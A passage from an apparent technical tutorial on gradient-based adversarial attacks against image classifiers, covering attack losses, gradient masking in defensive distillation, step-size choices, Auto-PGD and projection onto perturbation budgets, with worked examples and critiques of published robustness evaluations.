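| Attacked model | Ordinary PGD | One run per wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
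| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The gains are small, but ordinary PGD could not match them with more restarts. On MNIST the ranking is reversed. Gowal and colleagues examined how the MNIST model's gradients vary around test images and found that the model is far from linear, so a wide choice of starting points matters more there than the loss. MultiTargeted did better again on a smaller and more nearly linear MNIST model.

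The choice of attack can also change how models compare. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, a network with special denoising layers looked more robust to ordinary PGD than the same network without them, but the two looked about equally robust to MultiTargeted.

Targeting every wrong class takes one run per class, or 999 runs for each ImageNet photograph. Attackers usually try only the wrong classes with the highest logits at the original input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used the top nine, with a loss described below. In 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their targeted attack lowered robust accuracy further than an untargeted attack, by up to 12.5 points. The comparison favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs while the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST, the targeted attack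 did worse on six of nine models, consistent with what Gowal and colleagues found.

### Defensive distillation and the saturated softmax

The flat start of untargeted cross-entropy is more than a theoretical worry, because training can make a model so confident that the gradients round to zero. The classic case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed as a defence against adversarial examples. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

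pₖ = exp(fₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its output probabilities for the training images. They then train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100, and deploy it at T = 1.

Training divides the logits by T, so the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At T = 1, they are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner found that the ℓ₁ norm of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Logits this large saturate the softmax, so one class has a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others usually round to 0.

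In the original tests, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the adversarial examples still existed, and only the gradients had become useless for finding them, an effect known as gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner used the logit margin and succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ₂ perturbation for a random target class grew from 0.33 to 0.60, but the perturbations were still small.

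Targeted cross-entropy should also have worked if the software computed the logarithm and the softmax together, because its gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident of the right answer. The older L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues was targeted, but it failed on distilled networks because the derivative of the softmax itself had rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made it work again. The same change did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

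Pintor and colleagues later repeated the episode on 100 MNIST images. PGD with gradients through the softmax left the distilled model at 95% robust accuracy, while the attack that used the logits directly lowered it to 1%. Auto-PGD did no better than plain PGD when it used cross-entropy, leaving robust accuracy at 99%, because a better step rule doesn't help when there is no gradient to follow.

### Removing the scale of the logits

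A model can saturate without distillation. Multiplying all its logits by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. If the logits in the three-class example were 1,000 times larger, they would start at 600, 300 and 150. The probabilities of B and C would round to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and untargeted cross-entropy would have no gradient, even though the same perturbations would still fool the model.

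Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to be independent of this scale. Written as a loss to minimise, the untargeted version is

(f_y − max_{k≠y} fₖ) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

where f₍₁₎ is the largest logit and f₍₃₎ the third largest. The numerator is the logit margin. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the ratio stays the same. In the example, it is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 at the start with either set of logits. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change it either. The denominator also rewards points where two classes are close together and the third is well behind, which favours a change of class over a general loss of confidence.

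The DLR loss doesn't follow the sign flip. Its targeted version is a separate formula:

(f_y − fₜ) / (f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2)

With the original denominator, the ratio would equal 1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target class third, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator avoids this but requires at least four classes, so the targeted DLR loss can't be used in the three-class example.

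Rescaling the logits changes only the size of the plain margin's gradient, and a sign step removes that difference except at extreme scales. The margin and DLR losses should therefore perform similarly, and cross-entropy should do worse on some models. The tests of Croce and Hein mostly support this. Over 43 models with ℓ∞ defences, the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ₂ defences, the choice of loss made little difference.

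The choice of loss matters much more for some models than it does on average. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% with targeted DLR. Croce and Hein inspected this model's gradients and found that almost every entry was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Another model had a robust accuracy of 89.5% with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR.

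### Where the ratio fails

DLR has its own weakness, which Pintor and colleagues found while studying Deep Neural Rejection. This defence adds a class for rejected inputs to a trained network. It scores inputs with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, using features from several of the network's internal layers. Several members of the team had helped design the defence, and they say nobody had broken it before.

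The original evaluation used PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign and gave a robust accuracy of 75%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 2% with cross-entropy, but only to 20% with the DLR loss. The support vector machines give low logits to anything unlike their training data, so the logits are nearly equal far from that data. The DLR loss divides by a difference between logits to remove the effect of very large logits, so its denominator is extremely small there and the loss saturates.

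An 18-point gap on 100 images is too large to be due to chance. DLR did even worse on another defence that rejects suspicious inputs, where Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR.

Rejection also complicates untargeted attacks. The sign flip moves the input away from the true class regardless of where it ends up, and some of the original attacks on Deep Neural Rejection got stuck in the rejection class. Rejection counts as a wrong class under the formula, but it means the defender has caught the input. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss to keep the input out of that class and ran the attack for longer, which lowered robust accuracy to 3%.

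### A higher loss without an error

Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker even when its gradients are sound. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example with a ten-class model and two perturbed versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255.

| | Probability of the true class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy of the true class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
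| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | still correct |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | misclassified |

An untargeted attack on cross-entropy selects version 1 because its training loss is higher, even though version 1 doesn't fool the model. For version 1, the model spreads the probability not assigned to the true class over nine wrong classes, while for version 2 it puts most of it on one. The logit margin ranks the two correctly, at 0.40 for version 1 and −0.50 for version 2.

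With ten classes, the mix-up is possible only when the cross-entropy is between 0.69 and 2.30. The model must be wrong above 2.30, because p_y is then below 1/10, and right below 0.69, because p_y is then above 1/2. Both versions lie in between, where the cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the model is right. With 1,000 classes the upper limit rises to 6.91, so the range is much wider.

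To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and collected the images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. They put the rate at 1.5% to 3%. For the three models with detailed results, each comparison had 173 to 215 such images, and the PGD versions had a cross-entropy 0.10 to 0.20 higher on average. The loss may not have been higher on every image, so the true rate of this particular failure may be lower.

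Their remedy, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), changes the loss during the run. The first stage minimises p_y. With sign steps, this is the same as an ordinary attack on cross-entropy, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the direction of the gradient. In later stages, while the model is still right, the attack minimises

(p_y − p_w) / (p_w − p₍ₙ₎)

where p_w is the highest probability of any wrong class and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth highest probability overall, with n equal to the number of the stage. (A tiny constant keeps the denominator from being zero.) The numerator shrinks as the best wrong class catches up with the true one. The denominator grows as the nth class loses probability, which frees more of it for the leading wrong class. Once the model makes an error, the denominator changes form so that the attack keeps pushing the nth class down. A run of 500 steps goes through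 five stages of 25 steps each and repeats the whole cycle four times. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers by trial and error and list this as the method's main limitation.

The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-34 network and four kinds of adversarial training, SDM succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, 5.0 points more than PGD and 4.2 more than Auto-PGD. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, held to the same budget, also beat PGD by about three points. This suggests that much of SDM's improvement over PGD comes from comparing the true class with its strongest rival, and less from the stages.

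SDM's average success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but it used only 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, SDM succeeded on 70.3% of images in 3 hours, and AutoAttack succeeded on 70.5% in 112 hours.

Liu and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves and published them as a preprint. At least one of their claims goes further than their figures support. They describe SDM as the strongest attack at every budget, but in their CIFAR-10 results Auto-PGD is slightly stronger from 16/255 upwards.

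The four defences in the main comparison are all forms of adversarial training, which doesn't normally saturate the softmax. A distilled network would be a harder test for SDM because SDM's loss uses probabilities. The derivative of p_y with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y), which rounds to zero when the softmax saturates. An attacker would first have to divide the logits by a constant, as with cross-entropy.

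## The gradient step: direction, size and number

To update the input using the gradient of the loss, the attacker chooses a direction, a step size α and a number of steps n. A poor choice of any of these can make a weak model look robust.

### Steepest descent under each norm

Near the current point, a small move v changes the loss by about Σ gᵢvᵢ, where g is the input gradient. A longer move in the same direction changes it more, so "steepest" only means something once the attacker limits the length of v. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, define the steepest step as the one that changes the loss most among all moves of norm at most α. For an attacker who minimises the loss, this is

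v = argmin Σ gᵢvᵢ subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ α

and the answer depends on the norm.

- **ℓ∞:** this is the familiar sign step, v = −α · sign(g), which moves every value by the full α and lowers the loss by α Σ|gᵢ|.
- **ℓ₂:** the sum Σ gᵢvᵢ equals the length of g times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when v points directly against g, so v = −α · g/‖g‖₂, and the loss falls by α‖g‖₂.
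- **ℓ₁:** a change costs the same wherever the attacker makes it, so the whole step goes to the value with the largest derivative. The loss falls by α · max|gᵢ|.

In the three-class example, the gradient at the start was (3, −2) and the step size 0.04.

| Norm of the step | Move | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.040, +0.040) | 0.200 |
| ℓ₂ | (−0.033, +0.022) | 0.144 |
| ℓ₁ | (−0.040, 0) | 0.120 |

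The ℓ∞ step lowers the loss most only because it is longer. Its ℓ₂ norm is 0.057.

Changing one value per step is very slow on an image with 150,528 values. Attackers with an ℓ₁ budget therefore usually change the k values with the largest derivatives. Maini and colleagues draw k at random between 5 and 20 for each step and move each chosen value by α/k. They also skip values that can't move further without leaving the valid range. Otherwise the attack could keep choosing to brighten a pixel that is already fully white.

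The step normally uses the same norm as the budget. Suppose an attacker instead takes sign steps with an ℓ₂ budget. When δ is too long, the projection shortens it without changing its direction. Once δ points along −sign(g), another sign step only lengthens it and the projection undoes this, so δ stops changing. But for a linear loss the best direction is −g. If the entries of g follow a bell curve centred on zero, the attack achieves only about 80% of the possible fall in the loss.

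The opposite mismatch, ℓ₂-normalised steps with an ℓ∞ budget, mainly slows the attack. An input value whose derivative is 1,000 times smaller than another's needs 1,000 times as many steps to reach the edge of its allowed range.

### Why attackers discard the gradient's length

Ordinary gradient descent uses the raw gradient, x′ = xᵢ − αg, so it takes long steps where the loss is steep and short ones where it is flat. This often works badly for an attack, because the length of g depends on the scale of the loss and the model's confidence, neither of which determines how far the attacker should move. Maini and colleagues note that gradients at the original inputs are typically too small for efficient progress.

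Suppose every entry of the gradient g is 0.001 and the step size α is 0.01. After 50 raw gradient steps, each input value has moved by 0.0005, less than 2% of a budget of 0.031. Four sign steps with the same α are enough to reach the edge of the budget.

This mistake helped a defence called "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" look robust. The defence gives an ordinary classifier detectors that measure how much its decision changes around an input. Yu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, tested it with their own version of PGD, which left out the sign. Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with one of the detectors on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using 50 raw steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.031, and measured a robust accuracy of 77%. When they restored the sign and doubled the number of steps, the robust accuracy fell to 1%.

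They made both changes at once, but taking the sign of the gradient probably explains most of the drop. Fifty sign steps of 0.01 could already cross the budget many times over. The raw-gradient attack also failed on eight of ten images when the perturbation had no limit, so the budget did not cause those failures.

A larger α doesn't reliably compensate for short gradients. The raw-gradient attack that made Deep Neural Rejection look robust used α = 0.3, almost ten times the budget.

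Taking the sign loses information about magnitude, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) examines why sign steps are still preferred for ℓ∞ attacks, and notes that they push the perturbation towards the edge of the budget. That is the right place for it if the loss is nearly linear, because a linear loss has its lowest point at a corner of the ℓ∞ feasible set.

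### Steps that are too small or too few

In n steps of size α, no value can move further than nα. An attack that starts at the original input can therefore use its full budget only if

nα ≥ ε

After a random start, a value may have to move from one edge of the allowed range to the other, a distance of 2ε. An attack that starts from the original input and takes ten steps of 0.01 can move each value by at most 0.10, which is a third of a budget of 0.30.

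When the step size multiplied by the number of steps equals ε exactly, a value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if its derivative keeps the same sign at every step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) used ten steps of ε/10. With these settings, one reversal leaves the value at 0.8ε.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with classifiers for phishing links and network traffic. They rescaled each input feature to a standard deviation of 1, then attacked a small neural network with ten-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method, at budgets up to 0.30 (0.3 standard deviations). PGD did less damage than the fast gradient sign method, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

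They then varied the step size. The table gives their results on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic, as the model's accuracy averaged over all budgets from 0 to 0.30, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Furthest possible move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
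| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |
| Single step of size ε | ε | 0.713 |

PGD beat the single-step attack only at the two step sizes large enough to reach the largest budget. The original comparison used α = 0.01, so PGD did not benefit from a budget above 0.10. If it started from the original input, it would return the same perturbation at 0.30 as at 0.10, while the single-step perturbation kept growing with the budget.

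Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, but they wrongly treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough to cover a budget of 0.30, when those steps cover at most 0.10. They say the problem occurs at small budgets, where the projection cuts the steps short. They also consider the effect specific to rescaled tabular data, but the reach condition involves only n, α and ε, so it applies equally to images. Their advice to set α to ε divided by the number of steps would have avoided the worst of the problem, though it only just meets the condition.

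Too few steps can also hide a weakness when the reach is nearly sufficient. In 2019, Pang and colleagues proposed a defence that combines several networks and trains them to make diverse predictions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that this diversity is supposed to make minimal adversarial examples harder to find. The original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues repeated it on 100 images with α = 0.003 and ε = 0.031 and measured a robust accuracy of 48%, which fell to 0% when they used 100 steps.

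Ten steps of 0.003 can cover 0.030, or 97% of the budget, and the missing 3% is unlikely to explain why the attack failed on half the images. More plausibly, the attack had too few steps to correct its direction. A value whose derivative changed sign once ended at most 0.024 from where it started. The loss was also still falling on every image at the tenth step.

### Steps that are too large

A large step can jump over a minimum. Suppose the best change to one value is 0.025 and α is 0.04. The first sign step goes from 0 to 0.04, where the derivative has the opposite sign, so the second step goes back to 0. The attack keeps alternating between these two points and never gets closer to the minimum than 0.015. Raw gradient steps would shrink near the minimum, but sign steps always have the same length.

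Every sufficiently long run with fixed sign steps eventually repeats itself. If α = ε/4 and the attack starts at the original input, each entry of δ can take only nine values within the budget, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. The number of possible points is therefore very large but finite, so a long enough run must return to an earlier point. Since the next point depends only on the current one, the attack then follows the same path again.

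Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD often starts repeating itself early enough that stopping then saves substantial computation. They ran PGD with α = ε/4 for up to 1,000 steps on twelve defended models and stopped each run when it succeeded or revisited a point. On four of the five ImageNet models, the median unsuccessful run stopped after 72 to 88 steps. Stopping there cannot change the result, and it saved around 90% of the gradient computations on those models. But on two CIFAR-100 models, few runs repeated themselves within 1,000 steps, and the saving was below 2%.

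Successful runs were much shorter, with a median of two or three steps on each of the twelve models. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence of a thorough attack, because in an evaluation with 1,000 fixed steps per image, the last 900 may add nothing new.

### Shrinking steps and momentum

A small fixed step overshoots less but moves the example less far. Many attackers therefore start with large steps and shrink them during the run. The reach condition then applies to the sum of the step sizes, so shrinking them too early can leave part of the budget unused. If the step size falls linearly from α₀ to zero over n steps, the attack can move the example about nα₀/2. If it halves after every step, the attack can't move the example more than 2α₀, however long it runs.

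Momentum deals with overshooting in another way, by combining the current gradient with earlier ones. A common version for ℓ∞ attacks is

mᵢ = μ · mᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ − α · sign(mᵢ))

Here gᵢ is the input gradient at step i, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. At μ = 0 this is ordinary PGD, and at μ = 1 all gradients so far have equal weight. Derivatives that keep the same sign add up in m, while those that keep changing sign largely cancel. With momentum, returning to an earlier point need not start a cycle, because m will usually be different the second time. Maini and colleagues credit momentum with large gains in attack success and mention that it won a 2017 competition on adversarial examples.

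### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD combines momentum with a step size that adjusts to the progress of the run. The attacker chooses only the number of steps.

1. **First step.** The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the budget. Any value can cross from one edge to the other in a single step, so reach is no longer a concern.
2. **Momentum.** From the second step on, the algorithm first computes an ordinary projected step, z = Π(xᵢ − α · sign(g)) for an ℓ∞ budget. It then moves to xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + 0.75(z − xᵢ) + 0.25(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)), which is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous one.
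3. **Checkpoints.** At certain points in the run, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. **Halving.** The step size halves if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss. It also halves if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
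5. **Return.** After each halving, the search continues from the best point so far.

The second halving condition detects cycles that the first can miss. For example, the loss may fall for three steps and then jump back up on the fourth, over and over. Three quarters of the steps improve the loss, so the first condition is not triggered, although the attack makes no overall progress. Returning to the best point also matters, because a smaller step size helps little if the last large step has just left the promising region.

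If the step size halves at all eight checkpoints of a 100-step run, it falls from 2ε to ε/128. The early part of the run explores the feasible set and the later part refines the best point found. A longer run spends more steps exploring, so its loss improves more slowly at first but ends up better.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 models with ℓ∞ defences. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with the DLR loss. It lost mostly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

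On average, Auto-PGD did only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed step. Compared with the most reliable fixed-step version, which used momentum and α = ε/4, it lowered average robust accuracy by a further 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with DLR. The choice between cross-entropy and DLR made a larger difference to Auto-PGD's results than these gains. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that nobody has to find a good fixed step for each new model.

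Doldo and colleagues go further and claim that fixed-step PGD is often the stronger attack. On five of seven CIFAR models, fixed-step PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD, in four cases by 7 to 11 points. But their Auto-PGD results look too weak. For Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with the same loss and budget, slightly lower than the 62.02% that Doldo and colleagues measured with fixed steps. On the three models without a gap of 7 to 11 points, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other.

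### What theory guarantees

The standard guarantee for projected gradient descent covers raw gradient steps, not sign steps. It assumes that the feasible set is convex, which holds for ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ budgets, and that the loss is smooth. Smoothness here means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, for some constant β. If α is no larger than 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least

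‖xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ‖₂² / (2α)

The loss can't fall below its minimum, so the steps must eventually become short. After n steps, at least one of them satisfies

‖xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ‖₂² ≤ 2α · (L(x₀) − L_min) / n

A point is stationary if the step leaves it unchanged. To a first approximation, no small move from there within the feasible set lowers the loss. The theorem guarantees only that the attack approaches such points. A stationary point may be a global minimum, a poor local minimum, a saddle or part of a flat region, and the model may still classify it correctly.

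The assumptions are also doubtful for real networks. Many use ReLU, a function with a kink at zero, so their gradients can jump. Even for a smooth network, β is usually unknown, and a safe α could be too small to be practical.

Sign steps lose even this limited guarantee when α is fixed. Under the same smoothness assumption, and ignoring the projection, a sign step in d dimensions satisfies

L(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ L(xᵢ) − α Σ|gⱼ| + βα²d/2

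The bound guarantees a fall in the loss only while the average size of the derivatives exceeds βα/2. Below that, the loss may rise again, as in the example that alternated between 0 and 0.04. Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. This is true of sign steps, but raw steps do converge on a smooth convex loss if α is small enough. Doldo and colleagues note that shrinking the step size would let sign steps settle at a local optimum too, though that optimum might lower the model's confidence without causing an error.

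The better guarantee for raw gradients is of little use to an attacker. Where a model's gradients are tiny, the original input is already almost a stationary point, so an attack can satisfy the theorem while barely moving from it. The raw-gradient attack on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" could therefore be roughly consistent with the theory and still leave robust accuracy at 77%.

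## The feasible set and projection onto it

The step rules in the previous section ignore the constraints, so the tentative point x′ often lies outside the feasible set S. The projection replaces it with the nearest point of S:

Π(x′) = argmin ‖z − x′‖₂ over all z in S

The projection uses Euclidean distance, whichever norm measures the budget. If x′ is already in S, the projection leaves it unchanged. If S is closed and convex, exactly one point in S is nearest to x′, and for the common budgets the attacker can calculate it without a search.

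### One formula per norm

For simplicity, we first ignore the box constraint and work with the tentative perturbation v = x′ − x. The table shows how to shorten v when it exceeds the budget.

| Norm | Projection | Result for v = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε | for ε = 0.2: (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) |
| ℓ₂ | multiply v by ε/‖v‖₂ | for ε = 0.3: (0.254, 0.152, 0.051) |
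| ℓ₁ | move every entry towards 0 by the same amount λ, stopping at 0 | for ε = 0.6: (0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| ℓ₀ | keep the k largest entries and set the rest to 0 | for k = 1: (0.5, 0, 0) |

The ℓ₁ operation is known as soft-thresholding:

δᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0)

In the example, the entries add up to 0.9, so the attacker has to remove 0.3. Several small cuts add less to the squared distance than one large cut with the same total, so the attacker gets the closest point, (0.4, 0.2, 0), by subtracting 0.1 from each entry. This point is 0.173 away from v. Multiplying v by two thirds would also bring the total down to 0.6, but the result would be 0.197 away.

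In general, some entries reach 0 before the total is low enough, so the others must shrink further. To find λ, the attacker sorts the entries by size. If only the k largest remain above 0, λ is (their sum − ε)/k. The right k is the largest one for which the kth entry exceeds the λ computed from that k. Here k = 2 and λ = (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows in proportion to d log d.

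The ℓ₀ set is not convex, because the midpoint of two perturbations that each change one value usually changes two. The nearest point may also not be unique. For v = (0.3, 0.3) and k = 1, the attacker can keep either entry. The convergence guarantee for raw gradient steps assumes a convex set, so it doesn't cover ℓ₀ attacks.

### Adding the box

The attacker needs the nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the box constraint. This is easy for ℓ∞ because both constraints limit each value separately. Value i must stay between max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and min(xᵢ + ε, 1), so clipping each value to its range gives the exact projection. Clipping to the budget and the box one after the other, in either order, gives the same result.

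For ℓ₂ the order matters. Take x = (0.95, 0.5), v = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.25. The first value of x can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches 1.

| Method | Perturbation | ℓ₂ norm | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.05, 0.20) | 0.206 | 0.320 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.031, 0.248) | 0.250 | 0.309 |
| Exact projection | (0.05, 0.245) | 0.250 | 0.294 |

All three results are feasible, but rescaling before clipping to the box leaves about 18% of the budget unused, because part of the budget goes to a change in x₁ that clipping then removes. The exact projection uses that part to change x₂ instead.

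Wasting budget this way can also move an attack away from the best point. Suppose the loss falls as x₁ or x₂ rises, ten times as steeply for x₁, and the attack has reached (0.05, 0.245), the feasible point with the lowest loss. A gradient step leads to (0.15, 0.255), and exact projection returns the attack to (0.05, 0.245). Rescaling and then clipping moves it to (0.05, 0.215), where the loss is higher.

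With an ℓ₀ budget, keeping the largest entry may not give the nearest feasible point. Suppose that v = (0.4, 0.3), x is as before and the attacker may change one value. If we keep the first entry, the box limits it to 0.05, and the result (0.05, 0) is 0.46 away from v. Keeping the second entry gives (0, 0.3), which is only 0.40 away.

The box has the greatest effect on ℓ₁ attacks, because their budgets are so large. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use an ℓ₁ budget of 12 for CIFAR-10, compared with a standard 0.5 for ℓ₂ and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Without the box, an attacker could spend all 12 on a single colour value, although that value can never change by more than 1. Croce and Hein show that the exact projection onto both constraints is

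|δᵢ| = max(0, min(|vᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

where γᵢ is the room between xᵢ and the edge of the box in the direction of the change. If the entries already fit the budget once each is cut to its γᵢ, then λ = 0. The attacker can otherwise find λ by sorting, at essentially the same cost as for soft-thresholding alone.

Earlier ℓ₁ versions of PGD, including Maini and colleagues' version, applied soft-thresholding first and clipped afterwards. In the example with v = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.6, suppose the first value can rise by only 0.2. Soft-thresholding and then clipping gives (0.2, 0.2, 0), which uses only 0.4 of the 0.6 budget. The exact projection is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which uses all of it.

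Croce and Hein prove that the older, approximate projection never ends further from x in the ℓ₁ norm than the exact projection, and that it ends strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. It therefore cannot reach some feasible points. In simulated steps that changed fewer than 50 values at once, the exact projection stayed on the boundary of the ℓ₁ ball, while the approximate one ended far inside it. This matters in practice because SLIDE, an earlier attack, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

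They also ran several attacks with both projections on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two models. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered the robust accuracy in almost all cases, though only slightly for the older attacks. Their complete set of ℓ₁ attacks had a much larger effect, reducing one model's robust accuracy from a published 59.63% to 7.6%. But these attacks also adapt their step sizes and the number of changed values, and they start with a larger budget that shrinks during the run, so the projection explains only part of the drop.

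### Rounding to whole colour levels

Image files store only whole colour levels, so an attacker has to round the result before saving it. Rounding changes each value by up to half a level, or 1/510, which is a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255 but half of a budget of 1/255.

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, noticed that some adversarial examples, including ones from PGD, stopped working after rounding. At every step, they round a copy of the image, clip it to the feasible set and test whether it fools the model, but they continue the search from the unrounded image. Rounding that image too would erase any move of less than half a level, so an attack with a small step size would never leave its starting point.

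Rounding can't break an ℓ∞ budget that is a whole number of levels, because the ends of each permitted range are then whole levels too. It can break an ℓ₂ budget by adding up to √d/510 to the norm, which is 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, compared with a usual budget of 0.5. Rounding every entry of δ towards 0 avoids this but deletes all changes smaller than one level. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 spread evenly allows each value to change by only a third of a level, so even rounding to the nearest level would erase the whole perturbation.

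### The case against projection

Lin and colleagues object to projection itself, even when the attacker computes it exactly. The gradient of the loss is computed without accounting for the projection that follows, so it may keep pointing towards successful perturbations outside the budget. The projection will then keep cancelling the move, even if another direction leads to successful perturbations inside the budget.

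The guarantee for raw gradient steps implies that, with exact projection onto a convex set, no step increases the attack's loss if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. Sign steps with an ℓ∞ budget have a similar property, because clipping can shorten or cancel a value's move but never reverse it. The main risk is that the attack settles in a local minimum on the edge of the feasible set when a detour outside the set would have led to a better point.

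Some of the progress that a projection undoes was also useless. In the targeted run of the three-class example, the projection moved the attack out of class C, which contains no valid inputs.

Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) allows the detour. The attack may leave the feasible set, but the loss penalises it for doing so:

w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ oⱼ²

L_class measures progress towards the target class, and oⱼ is the distance by which value j exceeds its permitted range. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to oⱼ, so it pulls hardest on the values furthest outside their range. The weight w starts at 0.1 and halves whenever the point goes beyond a threshold outside the budget. The threshold moves inwards during the run, which gradually forces the point back towards the budget. CGD still clips the rounded copies that it tests, so every success it counts is feasible.

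Lin and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 100 steps on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models. On ImageNet, CGD found up to 13.6% more adversarial examples than the best previous version of Auto-PGD. Most of this improvement came from a new classification loss, which lowers all the logits above the target class's at once instead of only the highest. When Auto-PGD used the same loss, CGD's lead shrank to between 0.3% and 1.3% and was statistically significant in 11 of 16 comparisons. CGD also took 11% to 19% less time.

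CGD's small remaining lead may not come from dropping the projection, because CGD also uses a different optimiser, Adam, which takes account of the size of the gradient. Lin and colleagues also tuned CGD's starting threshold for each defence, between 1.5ε and 8ε, whereas Auto-PGD needs no such tuning. The results better support running both attacks. In 10,000 attempts on one CIFAR-10 model, CGD succeeded on an average of 199 images where Auto-PGD failed, and failed on 165 where Auto-PGD succeeded.

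### Other ways to respect the limits

Penalties like CGD's work for any constraint whose violation the attacker can measure with a differentiable function. But the attacker has to balance the penalty against the main loss, as Szegedy and colleagues do with the weight c in their attack.

A change of variables makes violations impossible. The one that keeps Carlini and Wagner's attack inside the box is

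xⱼ = (tanh(wⱼ) + 1) / 2

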